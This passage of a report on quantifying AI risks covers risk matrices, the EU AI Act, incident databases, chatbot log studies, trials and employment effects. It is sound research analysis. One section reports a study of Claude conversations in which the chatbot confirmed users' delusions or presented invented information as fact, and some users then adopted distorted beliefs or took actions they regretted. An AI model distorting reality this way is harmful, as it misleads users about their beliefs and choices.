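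Cronk and Shapiro, in *Quantitative Privacy Risk Analysis*, describe a related problem with counting only tangible damage. If someone hides a camera in your house and the assessor counts only your embarrassment on finding it, making the camera harder to find lowers the assessed risk. They therefore rate the violation itself, based on the extent to which the person knows about, benefits from and consents to the activity. They measure consequences such as lost money or time separately, each in its own units.

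Their method, FAIR-P, replaces likelihood scores with frequencies. An analyst estimates ranges for how many opportunities someone has to violate people's privacy in a year, how often they would take one, how capable they are and how difficult the safeguards make it. A computer then simulates the year thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges. In one simulated year of their invented example, a spammer sends 103,029 emails, 62,458 of them cause inconvenience, and the recipients lose a total of 41,356 seconds, or about eleven and a half hours. Unlike a score of 7 out of 10, these figures have units, so doubling one means twice as many emails or twice as much lost time. Cronk and Shapiro admit that the severity rating remains subjective, though they suggest surveying the people affected. The Open University's course page *Privacy Risk Assessment* advises students to sort risks into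 rough categories instead, because too little is known about future threats for a simulated score to mean much.

NIST (2026) released the final version 1.1 of its Privacy Framework on 8 December 2026. A new section on AI covers two risks that apply directly to CV screening, according to *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* (Pogorelec, 2026): a model may infer sensitive facts about a person, and may carry bias from its training data into decisions. An assessment under the voluntary framework considers how likely a problem is and what harm it could cause, and can reveal problems even where the organisation obeys every privacy law. In the 2025 draft, Anderson and colleagues described autonomy and dignity as "not fixed, quantifiable constructs", which makes them hard to score on a ten-point scale.

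### Compared with what limit?

Rights assessors have no threshold as definite as a toxicologist's reference dose for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Act requires whoever is responsible for a high-risk system to reduce that risk to an "acceptable" level, but doesn't define the level numerically. Under the draft NIST framework, organisations can mitigate, avoid, accept or share a risk, and privacy notices and consent forms count as ways of sharing it with individuals. A company could therefore lower its own share of the risk by having applicants tick a box, without reducing the risk to the applicants.

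Mantelero recommends that assessors ask at the start whether the organisation needs AI at all, and at the end whether another solution would achieve the same result with less risk to rights. Canada's questionnaire includes similar questions. For the CV program, the alternative might be recruiters who read every application. They would provide a baseline, but they can discriminate too, so the comparison works only if someone assesses them in the same way.

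### What a risk matrix gets wrong

Several of these methods use a risk matrix, a grid that rates a risk by crossing a likelihood level with a severity level. Many organisations number the levels and multiply. Suppose an assessor rates two risks from the CV program on scales of 1 to 4:

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Score with severity levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
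| The program discriminates against group B | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| The program reveals health details from CVs | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 |

With the usual numbering, discrimination is the more urgent problem. If the company numbers the severity levels 1, 2, 3 and 10 instead, the leak is more than twice as urgent as discrimination. The program hasn't changed, and both numberings put the levels in the same order. The assessor's ratings give only that order, so level 4 is worse than level 3 by an unknown amount. As Cronk and Shapiro point out, moving from 2 to 3 might mean a hundredfold increase in likelihood but only a doubling in severity, and the product of the two scores doesn't show this difference.

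The risk analyst Tony Cox, the best-known critic of risk matrices, calculated in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. One reason is what Cox called range compression. If "serious" covers anything from 20 to 500 lost interviews, shortfalls of 24 and 240 get the same rating. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a post on the management blog Eight to Late, notes that this problem affects every scoring method that uses ranges.

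A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. A simple matrix might split probability and severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.5. A risk is "high" if both are above 0.5, "low" if both are below, and "medium" otherwise.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Probability × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| In between | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.141 | Low |
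| Rare and grave | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |

The matrix gives the lowest rating to the risk with the largest expected harm. Whenever it rates two of these risks differently, it puts them in the wrong order, so it does worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. This happens when severe harms are rare and common harms are mild, which Eight to Late (2009) describes as quite common in practice.

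Cox proposed that a matrix is usable only if every risk in its top category is larger than every risk in its bottom one. The simple matrix meets this condition, because a "high" risk always has an expected harm above 0.25 and a "low" one never does. The condition does not guarantee that risks in the middle category, where many end up, are ranked correctly against those in the other two.

### What the defenders answer

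Matrices are popular for good reasons. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), which criticises them, acknowledges that they are simple, that their traffic-light colours need little explanation, and that people turn to them when there is little or no data. Rights assessors often have little or no data. The risk management writer Julian Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a way to get timely results from a workshop and present them clearly, but concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings.

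In reply to Cox, Julian Talbot argues that Cox's article tested poor examples. Its only table of consequences defined them badly, and it grouped probabilities into ranges without describing what each level meant. His point is fair as far as choosing a level is concerned. Assessors are more likely to use "serious" consistently if it is defined as "a person loses a job, a home or an essential service". But better descriptions cannot fix range compression or the reversed order, because the assessor in the example above knew each probability and severity exactly.

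A better defence for rights assessment is that a lawyer may reject the standard by which Cox judges matrices, which is expected harm, or probability multiplied by severity. A lawyer who puts grave harms first would agree with the matrix's rating of the rare, grave risk above the intermediate one, but would object that it also rated the frequent, mild risk above the intermediate one.

Mantelero responds by keeping the matrix and dropping the numbers. This removes the false arithmetic, but whoever colours the grid still has to decide whether "likely and serious" is worse than "possible and very serious". Mantelero accepts this, and asks experts to design the grid for each case and record every choice. The grid is 4 × 4 so that undecided assessors have no middle level to choose.

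That precaution seems sensible. According to Eight to Late, the consultant Douglas Hubbard found that 75% of responses on five-point scales were a 3 or a 4. If the two scales of a five-by-five risk matrix were independent, 56% of all risks would land in four of its 25 cells. A review of 30 oil-industry papers that promoted risk matrices also lists this clustering, called centring bias, among the known flaws, as summarised in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT.

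### Would two assessors agree?

A rating is of little use if it depends mainly on who gave it. Researchers could test for this directly by having several teams assess the same system separately and comparing the results. The nearest evidence concerns only the words on the scales. According to Eight to Late, research by Budescu, Broomell and Po found that people understood qualitative descriptions in hugely different ways, even with specific guidance on what the terms meant. One assessor may call "possible" what another calls "likely", which in the table above would cut the discrimination score from 9 to 6 and put it below the leak.

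NIST reports that organisations in its pilots used its privacy model to find new risks, rank them and explain them to senior managers. Such a ranking can be useful to the team that made it even if a second team would rank the risks differently. Cronk and Shapiro hope only that the same person or organisation will rate different situations consistently. This would let a company compare its own projects, but a regulator who wants to compare two companies needs ratings that are consistent across both.

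### Can rights be a quantity?

The arguments about scales have legal consequences in the EU. Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of a harm's probability and its severity. This definition is familiar from engineering, but the harms it covers include violations of fundamental rights, such as human dignity, free expression and a fair trial. Companies' duties depend on the result. Under Article 6(3), for instance, a company can take its system out of the high-risk class if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. Article 9 requires risk management for the systems that remain. Gasiola and colleagues note that the European Commission has not given a specific method for calculating risk, either in its original impact assessment or in later guidelines.

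Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, writing in 2022 about data protection law, treat fundamental rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. Mantelero quotes their conclusion that an organisation may not go ahead with processing that would clearly violate a right, whatever the risk calculation shows. Risk assessment is for "borderline" cases, where it is uncertain whether the processing would violate a right. If the CV program plainly discriminates, the company must change it or stop using it, even if its risk score is low.

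Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, also prefer legal reasoning to calculation. They propose that assessors describe how people might use a system, first in general terms and then in detail, from "law enforcement" down to "facial recognition". For each scenario, the assessor identifies the duties and rights involved and decides which should prevail if they conflict. The reasoning is "defeasible", meaning that a new fact can overturn the conclusion. This method suits the way courts work and gives a reasoned verdict on each scenario, but it does not measure how much worse one system is than another.

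### Severity first

Gasiola and colleagues argue that rights are compatible with quantitative assessment because the Act already balances competing interests. For example, it bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace but makes exceptions for medical and safety purposes. They interpret the Act as requiring two steps. Regulators first weigh the potential harm to rights against the purpose of the system, then weigh how much a rule would reduce the remaining risk against the burden it would place on companies and public authorities. A system belongs in the lowest class that leaves an acceptable risk.

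Everything then depends on what "combination" means in Article 3(2). The obvious reading is expected risk:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

where P(E) is the probability of each harmful event E and s(E) is its severity. Gasiola and colleagues think this reading conflicts with the Act, because a terrible but very improbable harm comes out as a small risk. The Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, and the ban does not depend on how probable harm is in a particular case.

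Gasiola and colleagues propose a "severity-first" reading, in which the regulator rates severity, sets a threshold, and estimates probability only for the systems above it. A very low probability can then move a system down a class, for instance from prohibited to high-risk. The Act's treatment of high-risk uses fits this pattern, since it lists uses with severe potential effects and lets a company argue afterwards that its own system poses little risk. Gasiola and colleagues also cite the 2024 HUDERIA text as support for treating probability as secondary.

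The order in which a regulator assesses severity and probability matters when resources are short. If the regulator can examine only two of four systems, starting with severity may select the two that could do the gravest harm, while starting with probability may select two that often do slight harm. A regulator that could measure everything and kept both thresholds fixed would select the same systems in either order.

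The Dutch government's model for assessing algorithms grades interference with rights almost entirely by severity. Serious interference with a right requires a justification, moderate interference requires due diligence, and slight interference carries no specific conditions. Mantelero considers this incomplete because a model that leaves out probability cannot assess the level of risk.

Severity-first balancing meets much of the objection from Yeung and Bygrave. Gasiola and colleagues accept that interference with the core of a right always outweighs a system's purpose, so the core acts as a boundary. Disagreement remains over what can be weighed against a right outside its core. Mantelero would balance a right only against a competing right or interest that the law protects, and only after rating the impact on each right separately. Tracking drivers in real time may make traffic management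 cheaper, but the saving does not justify the intrusion. Gasiola and colleagues also count the cost of regulation to companies, partly because EU law protects the freedom to conduct a business as a fundamental right. A critic could reply that this still allows commercial costs to be weighed against other rights, by treating those costs as a rights issue.

Their proposal also has a technical gap. They defend ranking severity without a unit, but their balance uses expected risk, which requires numerical values for s(E). They point out that economists often assume real quantities behind people's preferences, but a ranking does not determine those quantities. The severity levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 3, 10 give the same ranking but put the CV program's two risks in opposite orders. A ranking is therefore enough to apply the severity threshold, but not to weigh a reduction in risk against its cost.

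### Risk hacking

Every method in this section leaves choices to the assessor, which makes it vulnerable to "risk hacking", or choosing whichever interpretation of risk suits the company. For example, the assessor can choose which event to assess. The chatbot had a one-in-a-million chance of giving dangerous advice in any one conversation, but it was almost certain to do so at least once over a year.

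The company has the same latitude in rating the CV program. The program rejects 30% of the qualified applicants in group B, so the company could rate wrongful rejection as "possible". Over a year the program wrongly rejects about 144 of them, so the company could equally rate the event as "almost certain". If those ratings are levels 2 and 4, choosing the second doubles the score.

The company can also choose which figure to use when its data are uncertain. Its check of a sample of 200 rejected applicants was compatible with a wrongful rejection rate anywhere from 17% to 44%. A cautious assessor would use 44%, while a company hoping to avoid regulation would use 17%. If the boundary between two likelihood levels is 25%, they will report different levels from the same evidence.

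Severity scores are just as flexible. Courts sometimes consider how the affected person perceives a harm, but a company can choose whether to ask. The company also decides how far to trace the harm. It can count only the lost interview, or include the months the applicant then spends without work.

A regulator could prevent much of this by imposing one matrix and one definition of each term, but Mantelero warns that a fixed matrix is unlikely to suit every use of AI. Tailoring the matrix to each case, as Mantelero recommends, lets an honest expert be accurate, but it also lets a dishonest company choose the rating it wants. Mantelero's written record of choices would help because it lets an outsider see where a rating came from, and Article 27 already requires organisations to notify the authorities of their results. It would also help to require estimates of probability under several interpretations,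 as Gasiola and colleagues propose. The company would then have to report both the 30% and the near-certainty, and the regulator could decide which one matters.

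## Measuring effects on users, groups and society

Impact assessments rely on estimates that a company makes before release and can skew in its own favour. Once a system is in use, researchers can instead observe what happens to users by collecting incident reports, studying conversation logs, running experiments or comparing population statistics. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, calls assessing AI's effects on society a central goal of risk assessment, but also "very challenging".

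### Counting incidents

Airlines and regulators learn from accident reports, and several organisations are trying to build similar records for AI. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The table is based on a comparison in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

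| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | An event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads, directly or indirectly, to one of a set list of harms |
| Source | Mostly news articles that volunteers submit and editors check | News articles that language models sort |
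| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 events that could plausibly have led to one |
| Main weakness | 123 named people sent in 84% of the submissions | The same event can appear several times |

The OECD's larger total does not mean it has found six times as much harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched both collections for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many were general articles about the problem or repeated entries, partly because the monitor can count one event as several when articles about it are published more than four days apart. After the researchers removed these, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

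Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12, but a language model's estimate of how many harmful conversations those entries described rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and one about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

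Both collections also miss most harms. An incident is included only if somebody notices it, recognises that AI was involved, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report and accepts it as relevant. Suppose a chatbot's shocking reply has an 80% chance of passing each of these six stages, while an automated credit decision biased against certain postcodes has a 50% chance. About 26% of the shocking replies would reach the database, but fewer than 2% of the biased decisions would. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) finds the same gap for AI-generated scams, blackmail and intimate images, where researchers have documented plenty of cases but have little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

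### Scoring how bad an incident was

A simple count of incidents gives a rude reply the same weight as a death. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) therefore proposes that databases record each incident's severity. It defines severity as "level of impact or seriousness", which is as open to different readings as the scales in impact assessments. The OECD has also proposed a common reporting framework with a standard list of details to record, which would make different countries' reports easier to compare.

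The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of each incident for ten types of harm, from physical injury to damage to democracy, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. In June 2026 the tracker held 1,498 incidents and therefore 44,940 ratings. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* warns that severity ratings in such collections are often noisy, because raters have incomplete information and may disagree. It therefore uses the ratings only to rank harms by severity, not to measure amounts of harm.

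*AI Harmonics* (2025) also relies on order, so someone still has to rank the groups that AI can affect according to how severe the harm to each would be. The method then combines this ranking with how often each type of incident harms each group.

The choice of index can change which harms a regulator would tackle first, even when the ratings of the same 1,498 incidents stay fixed. In the Lorenz paper, environmental harm came last on the index for direct harm but was among the highest on two other indices, which combine direct, indirect and inferred harm and measure how concentrated the ratings are.

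### The missing denominator

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users one year and 400 million the next, and reports of harm rise from 200 to 400. The number of reports has doubled, but the rate has halved, from 2 per million users to 1. Both comparisons are accurate, so a newspaper could publish the increase while the developer publishes the decrease.

The rate can mislead too, because

reports = users × harms per user × share of harms that people report

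If people reported 20% of harms in the first year but lost interest and reported only 10% in the second, the true rate was 10 per million in both years. The chatbot was no safer, and the number of harms rose from 1,000 to 4,000.

Self-driving cars in California are a rare case in which all these figures exist. Companies that test them there must report each collision to the state within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's monthly collision counts with the entries on self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database and found a correlation of only 0.12. It also used each series to sort months into phases such as "rapid expansion". The two series gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Some mismatch was likely, since the database includes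 crashes outside California and omits most minor ones. Even so, the database alone was a poor guide to when collisions were rising.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that the incidents are due to more driving, not more dangerous driving. They may be right, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with no change in safety.

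Most kinds of AI have no measure of use equivalent to mileage. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues instead counted the "stars" programmers gave eight popular deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving less weight to older stars. A star shows that somebody liked a tool, but not that anyone used it for fraud. Readers may not notice how weak such evidence is. For example, four days after the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

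### Making companies report

Compulsory reporting would at least raise the share of harms that people report and make it steadier. Mengesha and colleagues found few such duties as of May 2026. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but no authority has to combine or publish the reports. California's law and a New York law that applies from 2027 cover only a handful of leading developers, and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither requires public disclosure.

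In November 2026 NIST published IR 8621, a report on managing incidents that involve AI, which NIST by then called "SI", for super intelligence. The report is based on a workshop held in May with more than 400 participants. It covers both attacks on these systems and harm from their misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, according to NIST's announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. Other areas for future work include collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. The announcement doesn't mention a severity scale or a way to count exposure.

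In their workshop presentations, Raunak and Cihon (2026, *AI Incident Management*) distinguished attacks on AI from harm that AI causes, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. But they also suggested that NIST might limit the harms it covers to areas such as national security and public safety, which would probably exclude a biased loan refusal.

In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) proposed a compulsory federal database of first-hand reports, with an anonymous channel for engineers and links to public registers of AI systems. Such registers usually list a system's purpose, inputs, outputs and owners. To turn reports into rates, the registers would also need to record how many people use each system or how many decisions it makes.

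### What the conversation logs contain

Companies that run chatbots can search conversations for problems instead of waiting for someone to report them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of distress.

| Sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
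| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the figure for users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

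OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare events can greatly change the results, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. Suppose 500 in every million users are planning suicide, and a detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 450 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so the company would report a rate of 0.145%, almost three times the true rate of 0.05%. A detector that missed most real cases could make the figure too low.

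In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment, which is closer to harm. The researchers, from the AI developer Anthropic and two academic groups, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a conversation as disempowering if it gives people false beliefs, leads them to value judgments that are not really their own, or gets them to act against their values. They could seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

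A small language model discarded conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model then rated the severity of problems in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. "Severe reality distortion potential", for example, means that Claude confirmed a delusion or presented invented information as fact. This was the most common severe problem, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations at that rate.

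The researchers also searched for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user returning to say they regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and had taken actions they regretted or that otherwise conflicted with their values in 0.018% (about 270). Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice rarely come back to say so.

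That is plausible, but it depends on how accurate the ratings are. In a comparison with human ratings, over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would pass it for all but the severe cases, which matter most here. The confidence interval for the 0.048% figure, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes in the ratings.

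The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. If programmers moved to another product, Claude's overall rate would rise even if none of its replies changed. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common over the year to late 2025 in conversations that users chose to rate, but they could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

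Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that measured harm by user satisfaction would have counted them as successes.

### Why a rate of distress is not a rate of harm

OpenAI's 0.15% could mean that ChatGPT makes some people suicidal, that people who are already suicidal turn to it for help, or both. ChatGPT could even be helping, if it persuades many of these people to call a crisis line. The logs would contain the same signs of distress in each case. To estimate the harm caused, researchers need to know how the same people, or very similar ones, would have fared without the chatbot.

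The quality of the replies is better evidence of the chatbot's own contribution. OpenAI estimates that an update cut the rate of replies that fell short of its suicide and self-harm guidelines by 65% in real conversations, but it does not give the rate before or after. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91%. Clinicians who judged replies across these sensitive topics agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so scores depend partly on who does the judging.

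Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate a trend for all chatbots in the US. They assumed that 0.15% of each week's users have a conversation about suicide or self-harm, whichever chatbot they use. They estimated how many of these conversations contained a bad reply using rates of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
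| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot replied badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad replies rose by about two thirds, but the chance of getting one fell by 44%. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both rose. The remaining 32% covers cases where the trends were too weak to classify.

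The 4 million figure is probably too high. The percentages for bad replies come from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, which it chose because they were likely to produce bad replies, and OpenAI says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The downward trend is more credible, provided that the tests exaggerate the problem by a similar factor for old and new models. A bad reply is also only a hazard, and nobody followed the people who received one to find out whether it harmed them.

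### Experiments on chatbot use

In toxicology experiments, researchers control how much of a chemical each rat swallows. The nearest equivalent for chatbots is a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 participants, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that the researchers registered their questions in advance and measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and emotional dependence and problematic use on scales from 1 to 5.

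Across all the groups, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell (coefficient −0.02 for each), while emotional dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04) rose. All four changes were statistically significant but small. If the coefficients are in scale points, loneliness fell by a fiftieth of a point. The researchers acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain the changes in loneliness and socialising, because the trial had no group without a chatbot.

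*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) shows why a control group matters. In its week-long experiment, people felt less lonely after each daily chatbot session. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, which had no chatbot sessions, perhaps because its members experienced the researchers' daily check-ins as a form of care. Chatbot users were still significantly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days, which supports a short-term benefit, though a smaller one than a before-and-after comparison would suggest. The analysis excluded people who dropped out, who may have benefited less from the chatbot.

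The MIT and OpenAI trial found a pattern that resembles a dose-response curve. People who used the chatbot for longer each day tended to end the month lonelier, more dependent on it and with less of a social life. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot, but participants chose how long to use it. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may feel lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot has no effect on them. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't correct for events during the trial.

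Surveys of people who already use companion chatbots also cannot establish cause, and their results are less clear. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Problematic use was highest in two quite different groups, labelled "lonely moderate users" and "fulfilled dependent users". Heavier users had smaller social networks, but they may have turned to a chatbot because they had few friends.

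Chatbots therefore have no dose-response curve of the kind toxicologists use. To draw one, researchers could randomly assign people to spend 0, 10, 30 or 60 minutes a day with a chatbot and compare the groups as assigned, including anyone who ignored the instructions. They could also ask a random half of heavy users to cut down, which raises fewer ethical problems than asking people to use a possibly harmful product more.

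Even a good trial with 981 participants would miss rare harms. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis in a given week, researchers would expect fewer than one case among them that week. Researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

### Jobs and the choice of comparison group

An algorithmic system can affect people who never use it. A graduate may fail to find work because an employer now gives junior tasks to AI, and neither conversation logs nor trials of chatbot users would include that graduate. Researchers look for such effects in employment statistics and have to choose a comparison group.

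Suppose employment of young people falls by 15% over two years in jobs that AI can partly do, such as programming and customer service.

| Comparison | Change in the comparison group | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| The same jobs and age group two years earlier | None, by assumption | −15 points |
| Older workers in the same jobs | +2% | −17 points |
| Young workers in jobs less exposed to AI | −10% | −5 points |

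Comparing young workers with older colleagues removes the effects of anything that affects the whole occupation, such as a slump in the software industry. Comparing them with young people in other jobs removes the effects of anything that affects young people in general, such as employers' reluctance to hire beginners when the economy is weak. The first comparison gives an estimate more than three times as large as the second.

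Findings from 2026 on whether AI has reduced young people's employment are mixed. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. How much of this gap can be attributed to AI depends on who the peers are and what else affected them. Head Topics reported in November that hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, and that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. The countries and measures differ, so the Canadian result does not refute the American one, but it shows why a fall in employment in exposed jobs is not enough to establish that AI caused it.

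The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. These results are compatible. If a firm with 1,000 employees normally replaces the 100 who leave each year but hires only 80 this year, its hiring falls by 20% and its headcount by just 2%. If fewer people leave because jobs are scarce, headcount may not fall at all. Hiring is therefore a better measure of harm to new graduates, while headcount is a better guide to whether existing staff are losing their jobs.

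Comparison groups can also affect each other. If 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and five move from the first group to the second, the groups become 95 and 105. This creates a gap of 10, although everyone still has a job. The five may well have suffered a harm, such as lower pay, but not the job loss that a study of employment appears to measure.

### Putting harms in a common unit

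Incidents, conversations, points on a loneliness scale and lost jobs are measured in different units, so they can't be added together. The usual candidates for a common unit are money and healthy life years. Money suits lost jobs. Someone who would have earned $3,000 a month but spends four months out of work has lost $12,000. However, this method counts the same four months as a greater harm to a lawyer than to a cleaner, because lawyers usually earn more.

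Healthy life years treat rich and poor alike. The World Health Organization's version, the disability-adjusted life year, adds early death and illness together:

healthy years lost = years of life lost + (years with a condition × disability weight)

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death, and researchers derive it from surveys in which people compare states of health. If a form of depression has a weight of 0.4, a six-month episode counts as 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 healthy years lost. The death of someone who would have lived another 60 healthy years counts as 60 lost, as much as 300 such episodes.

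Counting healthy years lost could put suicide, depression and injuries from self-driving cars on one scale. It would give a score of zero to a stereotype or privacy breach that makes nobody ill, and to a lost job unless the person's health suffers. To include the lost job, an assessor needs an exchange rate between health and money, and the choice of rate can reverse the ranking. Suppose an episode of depression takes away 0.2 healthy years and a lost job costs someone between $10,000 and $20,000. If a healthy year is worth $100,000, the depression is valued at $20,000 and is worse than the lost job. At $50,000 a year, it is valued at $10,000 and the lost job is worse.

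Measuring harm in a common unit also requires an estimate of how much harm the system caused, which the logs don't provide. If ChatGPT caused such an episode of depression in 1 in 1,000 of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning, the loss would be 1,200 × 0.2 = 240 healthy years. Mengesha and colleagues hold that a full analysis should subtract the harm AI prevents, so if ChatGPT also spared another 1,200 people an episode, the net loss would be zero. Under the definition of Richens and colleagues, in which one person's gain cannot cancel another's loss, the harm would still be 240 years.

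## Estimating the risk of rare and severe harm

Researchers can study distress among chatbot users by searching millions of conversations, but they have no such record for a disaster that has never happened. Analysts can still use probabilistic risk assessment, the method reactor engineers used. Those engineers knew roughly how often pumps and valves failed, while analysts of AI risk usually have to ask experts for the equivalent figures.

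Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out one of the most detailed procedures for estimating the risk of rare and severe harm. They designed it for four risks that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as systemic: cyber attacks, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. So far they have tested it in depth only on cyber attacks, and they do not claim that it works for bias or job losses.

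### Six steps from a scenario to a sum of money

Analysts first choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method. For cyber attacks, Murray and colleagues used standard lists of attackers, targets and methods to generate 560 combinations. They dropped the implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target, and kept a small set that reflects past incidents and the main ways AI could help an attacker.

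In the second step, analysts break each scenario into parameters that somebody can estimate:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

An attack has several stages and fails if any of them fails, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each stage after the ones before it. Dividing the attack into smaller stages makes each one easier to judge and to match with a test of AI ability. But analysts can only include the routes they think of, whereas an expert who judges the attack as a whole may allow for other routes without naming them.

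The third step is the baseline, the harm to expect without AI. Analysts take it from historical rates, incident reports and case studies. Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, and the three stages of an attempt succeed 40%, 25% and 20% of the time. Multiplying the stages gives a 2% chance of success. If a success does $0.5 million of damage, the baseline is

1,000 attempts × 2% × $0.5 million = $10 million a year

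Fourth, analysts choose indicators of an AI model's capability. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks because they are cheap and work on any model. A suitable benchmark is relevant to the scenario, accepted by the research community, and hard enough that the best models still score well below the maximum.

The fifth step connects the indicators to the parameters. Analysts rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty, pick about five, and ask experts a question about each: if this were the hardest task a model could reliably solve, how likely would an attacker using that model be to get through this stage? The answers give five points on a curve, and analysts fill in the rest. When a new model comes out, they can look up its score and read off the estimate. Suppose that for one model the experts expect 125 attackers to make 12 attempts each, and expect the first two stages to succeed 50% and 30%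 of the time. The third stays at 20%. The chance of success is now 3%, and the expected harm is

1,500 attempts × 3% × $0.5 million = $22.5 million a year

AI therefore adds $12.5 million.

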